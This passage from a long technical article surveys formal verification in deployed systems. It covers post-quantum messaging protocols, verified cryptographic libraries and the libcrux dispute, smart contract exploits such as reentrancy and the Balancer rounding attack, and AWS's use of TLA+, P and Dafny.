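Signal's users were safe from both attacks because the app's two kinds of key differ in length and carry a label, and because Kyber mixes the public key into the secret. But another developer could have followed the written protocol with a different KEM and been vulnerable. Signal revised the specification to require distinguishable keys and to bind the KEM key to the first message when the KEM doesn't already do so. The team then proved the revised version secure, having produced its proofs within a month of the protocol's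 publication. *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2024) also defines the extra binding property and proves that Kyber has it. This is about the best result one could hope for from verification at the design stage, since changing a paragraph is far easier than updating millions of phones.

The team acknowledges several limits to its proofs. The proofs assume that each person has separate keys for signing and key agreement, whereas Signal uses one key for both. They don't cover replayed messages, and the computational proof assumes that the quantum attacker only listens. Leaving details out of a model can also produce false alarms. The team's first ProVerif model omitted a field that labels each use of the KDF, and the tool reported several attacks that the real protocol blocks. In *Bundled Authenticated Key Exchange*, Hashimoto,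 Katsumata and Wiggers object that analyses of Signal's handshakes have relied on definitions tailored to each protocol, which makes the security results hard to compare.

Apple and Signal have since extended post-quantum protection to the keys that follow the first one. Their protocols use a "ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation, so that someone who steals the current keys later loses access. Apple introduced post-quantum ratcheting to iMessage in 2024 with its PQ3 protocol. *A Formal Analysis of Apple's iMessage PQ3 Protocol* (2025) describes a machine-checked symbolic proof in Tamarin that covers conversations of any length. Signal announced its own post-quantum ratchet in October 2025. It splits the large KEM keys into small pieces and attaches them to ordinary messages. Signal had the design analysed in ProVerif during development, and set up its build system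 to recheck proofs about the Rust code whenever that code changed.

### Proofs about the code

Much elliptic-curve code works with remainders after division by a large prime, often 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Ordinary processor registers can't hold 255 bits, so programmers split each number into pieces and carry between them. Division is slow, but 2²⁵⁵ leaves remainder 19 when divided by this prime, so they can instead multiply everything above the 255th bit by 19 and add it back at the bottom. With the prime 13 = 2⁴ − 3, the same trick turns 100 = 6 × 16 + 4 into 6 × 3 + 4 = 22, and then 22 = 1 × 16 + 6 into 1 × 3 + 6 = 9, the correct remainder. Programmers postpone carries to save time, and a missing carry may affect so few inputs that random tests never reach one.

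HACL*, a library from Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, comes with proofs that its code never reads or writes outside its own memory and that it computes what a mathematical description of each algorithm requires. According to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), 245,000 lines in the verification language F* yield 135,000 lines of lower-level code, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. Users must still trust F* itself, the translator into C, the C compiler and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, for example in code for machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

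Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, takes a prime and a processor's word size and generates code for arithmetic modulo that prime. A proof in Rocq shows that the code computes the correct result and that no intermediate value overflows. Google uses the output in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome. The trusted base includes Rocq's kernel, the definition of the arithmetic and, for the C version, the C compiler. The proof doesn't cover the handwritten code that calls these routines.

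Amazon verified the machine code of its s2n-bignum library directly, so the proofs don't depend on a compiler being correct. John Harrison, who had earlier verified floating-point algorithms at Intel, led the work in the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs show that each routine returns the right number, provided the formal description of the processor's instructions is accurate. AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, uses these routines.

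The routines in these projects were favourable targets because they are small, their mathematical definitions rarely change, and a browser can swap one in without redesigning anything else. Post-quantum code is newer and less settled, but verified implementations have followed quickly. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal as users of the ML-KEM code from libcrux, a Rust library that Cryspen maintains. Amazon has added an ML-KEM implementation to AWS-LC, with its C code proved memory-safe and its handwritten assembly proved correct. Microsoft Research describes a similar effort for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure, in which programmers write new algorithms in Rust and verify them in Lean.

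### Valid proofs and broken systems

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the four-message handshake in WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard, keeps the session key secret and lets the device and the access point correctly identify each other. Both properties still held when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 in 2017 with an attack called KRACK.

On receiving the third message, a device installs the session key and starts a packet counter. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again, and the device installs the same key again and resets the counter. An attacker can force this by blocking the fourth message. The device encrypts each packet by combining it, bit by bit, with a sequence K computed from the key and the counter. After a reset, two packets P₁ and P₂ can share the same K, which then cancels out:

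(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Anyone who knows or guesses one packet can now read the other without learning the key. The assumption that a device installs each key only once had failed. Nobody had written it down because the 2005 description had no step for installing a key. In 2020 Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger included installation, retransmission and counters in a Tamarin model and proved the patched protocol secure.

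Most proofs of correct output also don't cover timing leaks, which Spectre exploits in chips. Several implementations of Kyber divided a secret-dependent number by 3,329. On some processors, the time this division takes depends on the number, and researchers used the differences to recover secret keys. Bhargavan and his colleagues discovered this leak, KyberSlash, while verifying their own Rust code. A compiler can also create a leak by turning code that avoids branching on secrets into code that branches. Bhargavan says that libcrux has no formal guarantee against this in its compiled form.

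### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026 Kobeissi, Bhargavan's former co-author on TLS 1.3, began publishing defects in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. His firm, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had counted thirteen defects, nine of them in code that nobody had verified. One of these caused real decryption failures in Signal's new ratchet, because versions of the code for different processors used different byte orders. Another was a 32-bit message counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would reuse nonces and expose data much as KRACK did. In these cases, users had wrongly assumed that a library advertised as verified had proofs for all its code.

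The other four defects were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), in which "CE Labs" is Cryspen, works through three of them. ML-KEM stores numbers in compressed form, and to decompress a d-bit number x it computes

(3,329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

and discards the fraction. Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number. The formal specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 1, the standard gives 1,665 and the specification gave 2,496. Elsewhere the specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. In both places the Rust code was correct.

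A completed proof would have exposed these mistakes, since nobody can prove that correct code matches an incorrect formula. But the build settings made F* "admit" the relevant module, accepting its claims without checking them. The third defect, a false lemma in a proof, also went unchecked. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into one bit. By default the build skipped proofs in slow modules, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned them on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

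Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes the fourth defect, a false axiom about processor instructions in the proofs for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. Proofs that relied on this axiom were unsound.

Bhargavan's reply appeared on 12 February, the same day as the three ML-KEM findings, and doesn't address them. He writes that verified libraries still have bugs, usually in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code. He describes libcrux as an early release with only some modules verified, and says that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He admits to introducing one of the reported bugs, in a fallback path that his test machines never used. He also says that Cryspen runs verification automatically and documents what each proof covers, which is hard to reconcile with Kobeissi's account of the skipped modules.

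The argument became personal. Kobeissi says that Cryspen blocked his account and closed his proposed fixes before adopting them. A critic in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* calls his handling of the matter disproportionate and doubts his good faith. In its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), Cryspen credits him with first reporting two of the problems it fixed.

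Both sides are partly right on the technical question. None of the three ML-KEM findings shows running code that computes a wrong answer despite a completed proof, so Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means only code whose proofs someone has checked. However, users could not easily tell which code that was. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, and attributes the differences between the projects to how thoroughly each documents its proofs, reruns them and explains their scope.

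### When the mathematics itself is in doubt

Any computational proof also depends on its hardness assumptions. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, these concern problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its Claude models, for some of these problems. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that the company released machine-checked proofs with it. A proof checker can confirm a result that casts doubt on the assumptions behind other verified work.

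CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains why the assumption has not failed at the sizes in use. The algorithm's advantage grows with the degree n of each component of the lattice, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components. Attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expects the algorithm to improve, so it recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. PQXDH already combines two such schemes, but that would help little against a practical version of this attack, because a quantum computer able to run it could also break the elliptic-curve scheme.

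## Deployed smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. It pays out the money it holds according to its code, with no bank or court in between. On Ethereum, programmers usually write contracts in Solidity. A compiler translates the source into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the network's computers run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Each instruction costs a small fee, called gas. If a call runs out of gas, it stops and its changes are undone, but the gas is still spent.

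Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, explain why contracts suit verification. The programs are small because Ethereum caps a contract's bytecode at 24 kilobytes. Nobody can edit the bytecode once it is on the chain, so one proof lasts as long as the contract does. The money at stake can justify the labour. The EVM also acts like a chip's instruction set, and researchers have described it formally. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) presents one such description, written in Lean and tested against Ethereum's official test suite. Attackers benefit from some of the same features. They can read a contract's code and balances, rehearse a theft on a private copy, and collect the money within seconds of carrying it out.

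### Reentrancy

Suppose a contract works as a simple bank. It holds 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), of which Mallory deposited 1 and other customers 9, and it records how much it owes each of them. Its withdrawal routine has three steps:

1. Look up the caller's recorded balance.
2. Send the caller that much ether.
3. Set the caller's record to zero.

The caller may be another contract, and a contract that receives ether can run its own code before the sender's routine continues. Mallory withdraws through a contract that responds to each payment by calling the withdrawal routine again. The bank has not yet reached step 3, so his record still shows 1 ether and the bank pays him again.

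| Event | Ether held | Mallory's record | Sum of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Call 1 sends 1 ether | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Call 2, made from inside call 1, sends 1 ether | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Calls 3 to 10 each send 1 ether | 7, 6, … 0 | 1 | 10 |
| All ten calls finish with step 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The bank is supposed to maintain the invariant

ether held ≥ sum of all records

An ordinary withdrawal breaks it briefly between steps 2 and 3, when the bank holds 9 ether and its records add up to 10. This would be harmless if no other code could run at that moment, but Mallory's code does run then, and by the end the bank holds nothing and owes 9 ether.

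Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes the flaw. The bank now sets Mallory's record to zero before paying him, so it holds 10 ether and owes 9 when it sends the payment. If his contract calls again, his record is already zero and he receives nothing. The invariant holds after every step. If the payment fails, the bank cancels the whole call, which restores the record.

In June 2016 an attacker used this flaw against the DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) puts the theft at more than $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the ledger to return the money, and those who refused kept using the original ledger as a separate currency.

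Programmers can also prevent reentrancy with a lock, which a routine sets when it starts and clears when it finishes. Other routines that move money cannot run while the lock is set. The exchange Curve had such locks in its source code when attackers drained several of its pools in July 2023. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, traces the theft to three releases of the compiler for Vyper, another contract language. Those releases gave each routine its own lock where the source code specified one shared lock. An attacker who received ether partway through a withdrawal could therefore call the deposit routine. A proof about the source code that assumed the compiler was correct would have missed this.

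Baek ran the same kind of attack on the flawed bytecode, inside a formal description of the EVM. The attacker ended up with 1,906 pool tokens, while the contract's recorded total was 1,800. For a later Curve pool, built with a corrected compiler, Baek proved from the bytecode that the lock blocks such calls.

### The deposit contract

Anyone who wants to help run Ethereum as a validator, proposing and checking new blocks of transactions, must first send a stake of ether to the deposit contract. The contract keeps a compact summary of all deposits in a Merkle tree. At the bottom of the tree are hashes of the deposits, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. Each higher node is the hash of the two nodes below it. With four deposits, the top node, or root, is

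h(h(v₁, v₂), h(v₃, v₄))

and a change to any deposit would almost certainly change it. The real tree has 32 levels above the deposits and room for 2³² of them, so rebuilding it for each deposit would be far too expensive. The contract therefore stores about one value per level. When v₃ arrives, the contract needs only the stored value h(v₁, v₂) and the hash of the empty places, and never has to read v₁ or v₂ again. The code for this is short, but it is hard to see that it is right.

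The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the platform's development, paid to have the contract verified before its launch. Engineers at the company Runtime Verification proved that the shortcut gives the same root as building the whole tree. They then checked the compiled contract, about 3,000 instructions, against a specification of what each routine should do within a single transaction. The work took seven person-weeks.

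Formal verification of Ethereum's deposit contract found several bugs. The engineers had thought the algorithm, which stores deposits in a tree, was correct until they failed to prove it. If every place in the tree was full, the contract returned the root of an empty tree. Nobody could have triggered this in practice, because the tree had 4.3 billion places, each deposit required at least 1 ether, and fewer than 130 million ether existed. The developers fixed it anyway by leaving the last place unused. A compiler bug also added a stray byte to one of the contract's outputs, which checking the source code alone would not have revealed. Finally, the contract accepted a malformed request of 196 bytes instead of the required 356 and recorded meaningless data, so a depositor with faulty software could have lost their stake.

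In another bug, the compiled code passed a fixed amount of gas to some of Ethereum's built-in routines, so every deposit would fail if an upgrade raised the amount they needed. The engineers missed this at first because they had specified only the rules in force at the time. They found the missing requirement late, by reading and talking, after the contract's developers had reviewed the specification with them.

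Part of the proof about the algorithm was still on paper. Cassez wrote a fully machine-checked one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It took 12 person-weeks, and almost 90% of its roughly 3,500 lines are proofs and the definitions they use. The contract's developers had expected a loop in the deposit routine always to exit from the middle, but they weren't sure, so they added a line after it that would abort the call. Cassez proved that the contract can never reach this line and that one of the loop's two tests is redundant. The deployed contract kept the test, which uses a little extra gas on every deposit.

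By then the developers had rewritten the contract in Solidity. Baek points out that they compiled the deployed version with a newer compiler release, whose output the earlier bytecode proofs did not cover. Baek has now proved a stronger result about the deployed bytes. Under the rules in force since May 2025, after any sequence of valid blocks, the contract's storage represents its starting deposits followed by exactly the new ones that succeeded, in order. But under those rules Ethereum reads new deposits from messages that the contract writes to a log, and no longer checks them against the root. Baek proves that a single deposit writes the right message, but has not yet proved that the log as a whole matches the deposits.

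### The Certora Prover and the Balancer loss

Projects like these need specialists. The Certora Prover, a commercial tool, automates more of the work. An engineer writes rules about a contract, and the tool turns the rules and the bytecode into formulas for SMT solvers. If the arithmetic is too hard for the solvers, the engineer can replace part of it with a simpler description.

In 2022 the company used the tool on Balancer v2, an exchange on which people trade against pools of tokens that others have deposited. Depositors receive pool tokens, which represent shares of the pool. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two properties that it proved of the Stable Pools, which are meant for assets of similar value:

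- The users' pool tokens never add up to more than the recorded total.
- Nobody can create pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

These guarantees are useful. The attack on Curve's flawed bytecode, for example, violates the first. In its account, Certora mentions no bugs found in that review.

On 3 November 2025 attackers drained a group of Balancer v2 pools. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts Balancer's own loss at about $113 million, with a further $16 million lost by two projects derived from it. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million was later recovered.

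The cause was a rounding error. Before calculating a price, a pool multiplies each amount by a scaling factor that puts different tokens on a common scale, and then discards the fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, work through a swap in which the attacker took out 17 units of a token, each unit a billionth of a billionth of a whole one. The factor was about 1.058:

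17 × 1.058 ≈ 17.99, which the contract rounded down to 17

The pool therefore charged the attacker for about 5.5% less than they took. In a normal trade the error is also less than one unit, but out of perhaps 18 billion billion, so nobody would notice it.

The error became significant when the attacker nearly emptied the pools. Balancer lets a user combine many swaps and settle the difference at the end, so the attacker could trade borrowed pool tokens for almost all of a pool's assets. The attacker then repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first left a tiny balance, often 18 units, the second took 17 of them at the wrong price, and the third restored the pool for the next round. Each cycle reduced the value that the pool calculated for its own tokens. At the end, the attacker bought back the borrowed pool tokens at the reduced price and kept the difference.

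Several firms had reviewed Balancer's code, but their reviews did not cover the flaw. OpenZeppelin audited the original pools in early 2021, when the scaling factors adjusted only for the number of decimal places and caused no rounding. A comment in the code warned that this would hold only as long as nobody overrode the scaling function. Balancer's developers began overriding it that July to include exchange rates, and in September they added the type of pool that the attackers later targeted most. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin's second audit, which ended that month, did not cover any of the pools with the change.

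Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the firm reported the same rounding problem in a related kind of pool in October 2021, but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it and marked it "undetermined severity". When the firm reviewed the vulnerable pools themselves in 2022, the agreed scope excluded the mathematical library.

No proof failed here, because neither of Certora's properties limited what a swap could do. Suppose a pool has assets worth 100 and has issued 100 pool tokens, and unfair swaps remove assets worth 60. The users' tokens still add up to the recorded total, and nobody has created new ones, so both properties hold while each token falls in value from 1 to 0.4. In its post-mortem, Certora names two properties that would have caught the flaw. One is that swapping a token for another and back never yields a gain. The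 other is that no operation reduces the value of a pool token. If A is the value of the pool's assets and T the number of pool tokens, with primes for the values afterwards, this second property is

A′ / T′ ≥ A / T

The example breaks it at once, since 40/100 is less than 100/100.

It is less certain that the tool could have checked these properties in 2022. Certora says that simplifying the pools' mathematics made the proofs easier but can hide small rounding errors. The central contract of Balancer's next version is still too complex for a full proof, so Certora checked the round-trip rule on a simplified pool and added tests elsewhere. Trail of Bits considers formal verification a complement to fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and which it rates as the most effective technique for invariants of this kind. Trail of Bits has an interest in this view because it makes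 two fuzzers, but its fuzzing found similar rounding errors in Balancer in 2021.

Baek has proved a property of this kind on the deployed bytecode of a simpler exchange, Uniswap V2. Each Uniswap V2 pool holds reserves r₀ and r₁ of two tokens and has T shares outstanding. Baek shows that, with the protocol's own fee off and as long as some shares remain, √(r₀ × r₁) / T never falls, even with the contract's rounding.

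### Prices, keys and other contracts

That result depends on other people's code. A Uniswap pool gets its token balances by calling the tokens' own contracts, which could return any number. Baek therefore assumes that the reported balances have not shrunk unexpectedly at certain steps. Baek has not proved this assumption for any real token, and it may fail for tokens that automatically reduce everyone's balance.

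√(r₀ × r₁) / T also doesn't measure market value. Suppose a pool contains 100 ether and 100,000 dollar-backed coins when ether costs $1,000. If the price rises to $4,000, traders will buy the pool's cheap ether until it holds 50 ether and 200,000 coins (ignoring fees). The product of the reserves is 10 million before and after, so the theorem holds. Every trade followed the rules, but the pool is now worth $400,000, while depositors who had kept their tokens would have $500,000. Showing whether people have good reason to deposit on these terms requires a different kind of proof, one about incentives.

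Many contracts also depend on a price feed, or oracle, because a blockchain has no direct access to outside markets. Take a contract that lends up to 80% of the value of a borrower's collateral. A borrower deposits 1,000 tokens worth $1 each, then buys enough of this thinly traded token to push its reported price to $10 for a few minutes. The contract values the collateral at $10,000 and lends $8,000. The borrower never repays, the price falls back, and the lender is left with tokens worth about $1,000. At the moment of the loan the contract met its specification exactly:

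loan ≤ 0.8 × reported price × number of tokens

The false assumption was that the lender could sell the collateral at the reported price. This is a model gap of the same kind as the thermostat's faulty sensor, except that here somebody profits from causing the error. Trail of Bits notes that attackers were already manipulating price feeds in 2022. Averaging prices over time makes manipulation more expensive, and Uniswap's pools keep running totals for calculating these averages. Baek proves that the pools add up the totals correctly, but the proof doesn't cover whether the prices came from honest trading.

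Keys are a further weakness. Although nobody can edit a contract's bytecode, many contracts forward their calls to another contract, and an administrator can change which one. Anyone who steals the administrator's key can therefore replace verified code with other code. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which kept the money in a Safe wallet, a contract that acts only when enough keyholders sign. The thieves tricked the keyholders into signing away control of the wallet by tampering with the web page they used. Trail of Bits classes the theft as a failure of operational security. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou have since used AI agents to prove that the bytecode of Safe's main contract matches a readable specification, but the theft did not depend on a bug in that contract.

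### Verifying the proofs that run Ethereum

Ethereum's developers are now trying to verify part of the platform itself. Computers on the network currently confirm a block by rerunning its transactions. The developers want to let them check a short cryptographic proof instead, which a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, would produce by running the transactions once. The proof would show only that the machine had followed the contracts' code, so the transactions that drained Balancer would have received a valid proof too. But a bug in the zkVM could be much worse than a bug in one contract, because the network might accept a block that created ether from nothing.

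Alex Hicks leads the project, which the Ethereum Foundation describes in *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative*. According to *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026*, the plan covers the program that processes blocks, the software that produces the cryptographic proofs and the software that checks them. Outside teams are working on parts of the plan. For example, Certora's *Securing zkEVM Optimizations with Formal Verification* (2026) announces a grant to verify a technique for producing the proofs more efficiently.

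This is much harder to verify than a 24-kilobyte contract that never changes. Hicks (2026) calls it a "large, complex, and unstable stack" and says challenges remain after more than a year of work by many teams.

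## Cloud systems in production

Unlike a blockchain, which processes transactions one at a time in an order that all its computers agree on, a cloud service runs on thousands of machines at once, with no fixed order of events. Messages arrive late or twice, machines crash halfway through a task, and engineers change the code while customers are using it. Rare events also happen often at this scale. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that Amazon's storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013. At that rate, a fault that affected one request in a billion would occur about every fifteen minutes.

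Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has described its use of formal methods in unusual detail. Its engineers have used a language called TLA+ mainly to check designs. They have verified code with Dafny, the language Cassez used for Ethereum's deposit contract.

### Checking a design in TLA+

Leslie Lamport created TLA+ for describing a system as a set of states and the steps permitted between them. A model checker called TLC then tries every order in which those steps can occur. Suppose a record holds a balance of 100. Process A wants to add 10 to it and process B wants to add 20. Each process reads the balance into a private copy, then writes back the copy plus its own amount. If x is the record and a is A's copy, and a prime marks a value after the step, A's two steps are

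Read: a′ = x

Write: x′ = a + 10

B's steps look the same, with its own copy and 20 in place of 10. The specification requires x = 130 once both processes have finished. TLC would return a counterexample such as this one:

| Step | Record | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none | none |
| A reads | 100 | 100 | none |
| B reads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A writes | 110 | 100 | 100 |
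| B writes | 120 | 100 | 100 |

Process B has overwritten the 10 that process A wrote. The four steps, a read and a write by each process, can occur in six orders, and four of those orders lose a write. A test that runs one process after the other won't show the problem. TLC would also miss it if the engineer described each update as a single step, because nothing could then happen between the read and the write. The choice of what counts as one step is therefore an assumption about the real system that could be wrong.

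The requirement in this example is a safety property, which rules out bad states. Engineers can also state liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request. They have to describe the environment too, including lost messages, failing disks, crashes and operators' actions.

### From TLA+ to a mix of methods

Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. Tim Rath, who created the mechanisms that copy data between machines in Amazon's database DynamoDB, had tested the code with simulated network failures, run it for long periods under heavy load and written detailed informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and describing the design in it. The model checker TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose customers' data. Triggering the bug took at least 35 steps, in which a particular series of failures and recoveries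 overlapped with other work. Extensive reviews of the design and the code had missed it, and Rath is convinced that more work of that kind would not have found it.

Newcombe and colleagues list six specifications from Amazon's more complex systems:

| System | Part described | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Redistribution of stored data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
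| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs, some needing runs of 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and confirmation of an optimization |

The model checker missed the bug in the lock manager because the bug violated a liveness property and the engineers had checked only safety properties. In another case, an engineer tried TLA+ on a known bug that his team had found only after months of testing. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, found it in a few seconds. It then showed that the fix his team had designed and reviewed still allowed the same failure through a different sequence of steps.

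The engineers who reported these bugs had come to like the method, but each bug is a specific fault that anyone with the specification can reproduce, as with the bugs at Intel and Arm. The engineers also valued being able to check a risky optimization before building it. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that Amazon later used formal descriptions to find a way to commit a transaction in its Aurora database in one and a half network round trips instead of two.

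In 2014 seven teams at AWS were using TLA+, and Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers got useful results within two or three weeks. Brooker and Desai found that this didn't hold as the method spread, because many engineers struggled with a language that looks more like mathematics than programming. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which programmers describe a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. When the S3 team changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, it used P to remove several design bugs before they reached customers.

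Most of the other methods that Brooker and Desai describe are forms of testing. In deterministic simulation, engineers run a whole distributed system inside one program that controls every delay and the order of every message, so they can repeat a failure exactly. To test a version of Aurora that splits its data between machines, engineers generated large numbers of random queries and compared its answers with those from the version that doesn't split data. Engineers also cause failures deliberately, and Amazon's shop ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. AWS uses full proof where the investment seems worthwhile, mainly at security boundaries such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and the computer that hosts it. Brooker and Desai suggest that the most important use of formal specifications may be to supply the right answers for tests.

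### Contracts in Dafny

A Dafny programmer writes a contract for each routine, and an SMT solver checks the code against it. This routine adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

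The line that begins with "requires" is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which the routine promises in return. The invariant has to hold before and after every pass through the loop. It holds at the start, when i and s are both 0. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because the pass adds 2(i + 1) to the left side and

i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)

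The loop stops when i reaches n, and the invariant then implies the postcondition. If the programmer swapped the two lines inside the loop, Dafny would reject the program.

### The authorization engine

Whenever someone asks an AWS service to read a file or start a server, an authorization engine decides whether to allow the request. The engine handles over a billion requests a second for more than 200 services. Customers write policies containing rules that allow or deny certain actions. The engine grants a request if at least one matching rule allows it and none denies it, and refuses it otherwise.

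*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon replaced this engine with a verified one. The old engine was a Java program about ten years old, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure a change was safe. They judged the Java code too difficult to verify directly, so they wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java. The project took four years. About a third of the effort went into the specification, code and proofs, another third into the translation, and the rest into testing.

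The team had no published standard to work from, as a cryptographer or a chip designer would, so it reconstructed the specification from the old code and its documentation. The specification was itself a program, though a slow one, which allowed the team to run it against the old engine on generated inputs. Those runs exposed 13 differences at an early stage. The team also proved 52 statements about the specification, to check that it had the properties people expected. One has this contract, in words:

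- **Requires:** some policy contains a rule that matches the request and denies it.
- **Ensures:** the answer is a denial.

The team then wrote faster code and proved that each routine returns the same result as its counterpart in the specification. For example, a rule may apply to file names that match the pattern photo-*.jpg, where the star stands for any text. The specification tries every possible length for that text, so its running time can grow exponentially, while the verified routine's grows only with the square of the input's length. The finished engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proofs.

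The proofs were hard to maintain because they were brittle. An SMT solver searches for an argument by rules of thumb, so an unrelated edit can change the search and make a working proof fail. Most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of proof tasks it rated as brittle from 41 to 4, largely by spelling out more of the argument. In the part of the engine that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

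Throughout 2023 the team ran the new engine in the background on real requests, while the old one still made the decisions. The team started with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them. The two engines gave different answers for seven reasons, all mistakes or omissions in the specification. In one case, the team had simplified the specification by ignoring milliseconds in dates, because a policy change takes seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. The old engine compared milliseconds, which changed the answer for some real requests. The eighth version gave the same answers as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and ran the old one in the background for another month without finding a difference. The new engine responded 65% faster on average.

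The proof could not have caught the seven mismatches, because it compared the new code only with the specification. Customers needed the new engine to match the old one, whose behaviour nobody had fully written down. Testing was also the main check on the translator, which Amazon wrote but did not verify, and on 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's standard libraries. The proof adds coverage of requests that no customer has sent yet and makes changes safer. While the background tests were running, the team made several optimizations and proved each one, and none caused a mismatch.

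Few verification projects have a working predecessor that can supply 10¹⁵ correct answers. Even here, "correct" means only that the new engine does what the old one did. If the old engine had an unnoticed flaw, the new one probably has it too, unless one of the 52 statements rules it out.

Cedar, a policy language that AWS introduced in 2023, had no old behaviour to preserve. Its developers wrote the production program by hand in Rust and tested it on random inputs against an executable specification for which they had proved security properties. They first wrote the specification in Dafny (the version Brooker and Desai describe) and later moved it to Lean (the version Chakarov and colleagues discuss). Users now have to trust Lean's small kernel instead of an SMT solver, but the developers still rely on testing to connect the specification to the Rust program. Chakarov and colleagues therefore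 claim somewhat higher assurance for their own engine, whose production code is translated from the verified code.

### From the design to the running code

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the running code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "We don't." A team might fix the lost write above by adding a lock to the design and checking it in TLA+. If a programmer then forgets the lock in one routine, the balance will still be wrong even though the check of the design remains valid. This is the problem of conformance, and engineers have several ways to reduce it.

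One is trace checking. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks whether the design in P permits the sequence of events in a running system's logs. It can reveal a missing lock, but only if the fault occurs and the logs record enough to show it. Engineers at the database company MongoDB, who also use TLA+, reported in 2020 that they had tried trace checking on their replication protocol and found it impractical, because the specification was far more abstract than the code. They had more success with another system by generating test cases from the specification and running them against the code.

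Another way is to generate the code from a verified program, as the authorization team did. The programmer then can't forget the lock, but users have to trust that the translator produces correct code.

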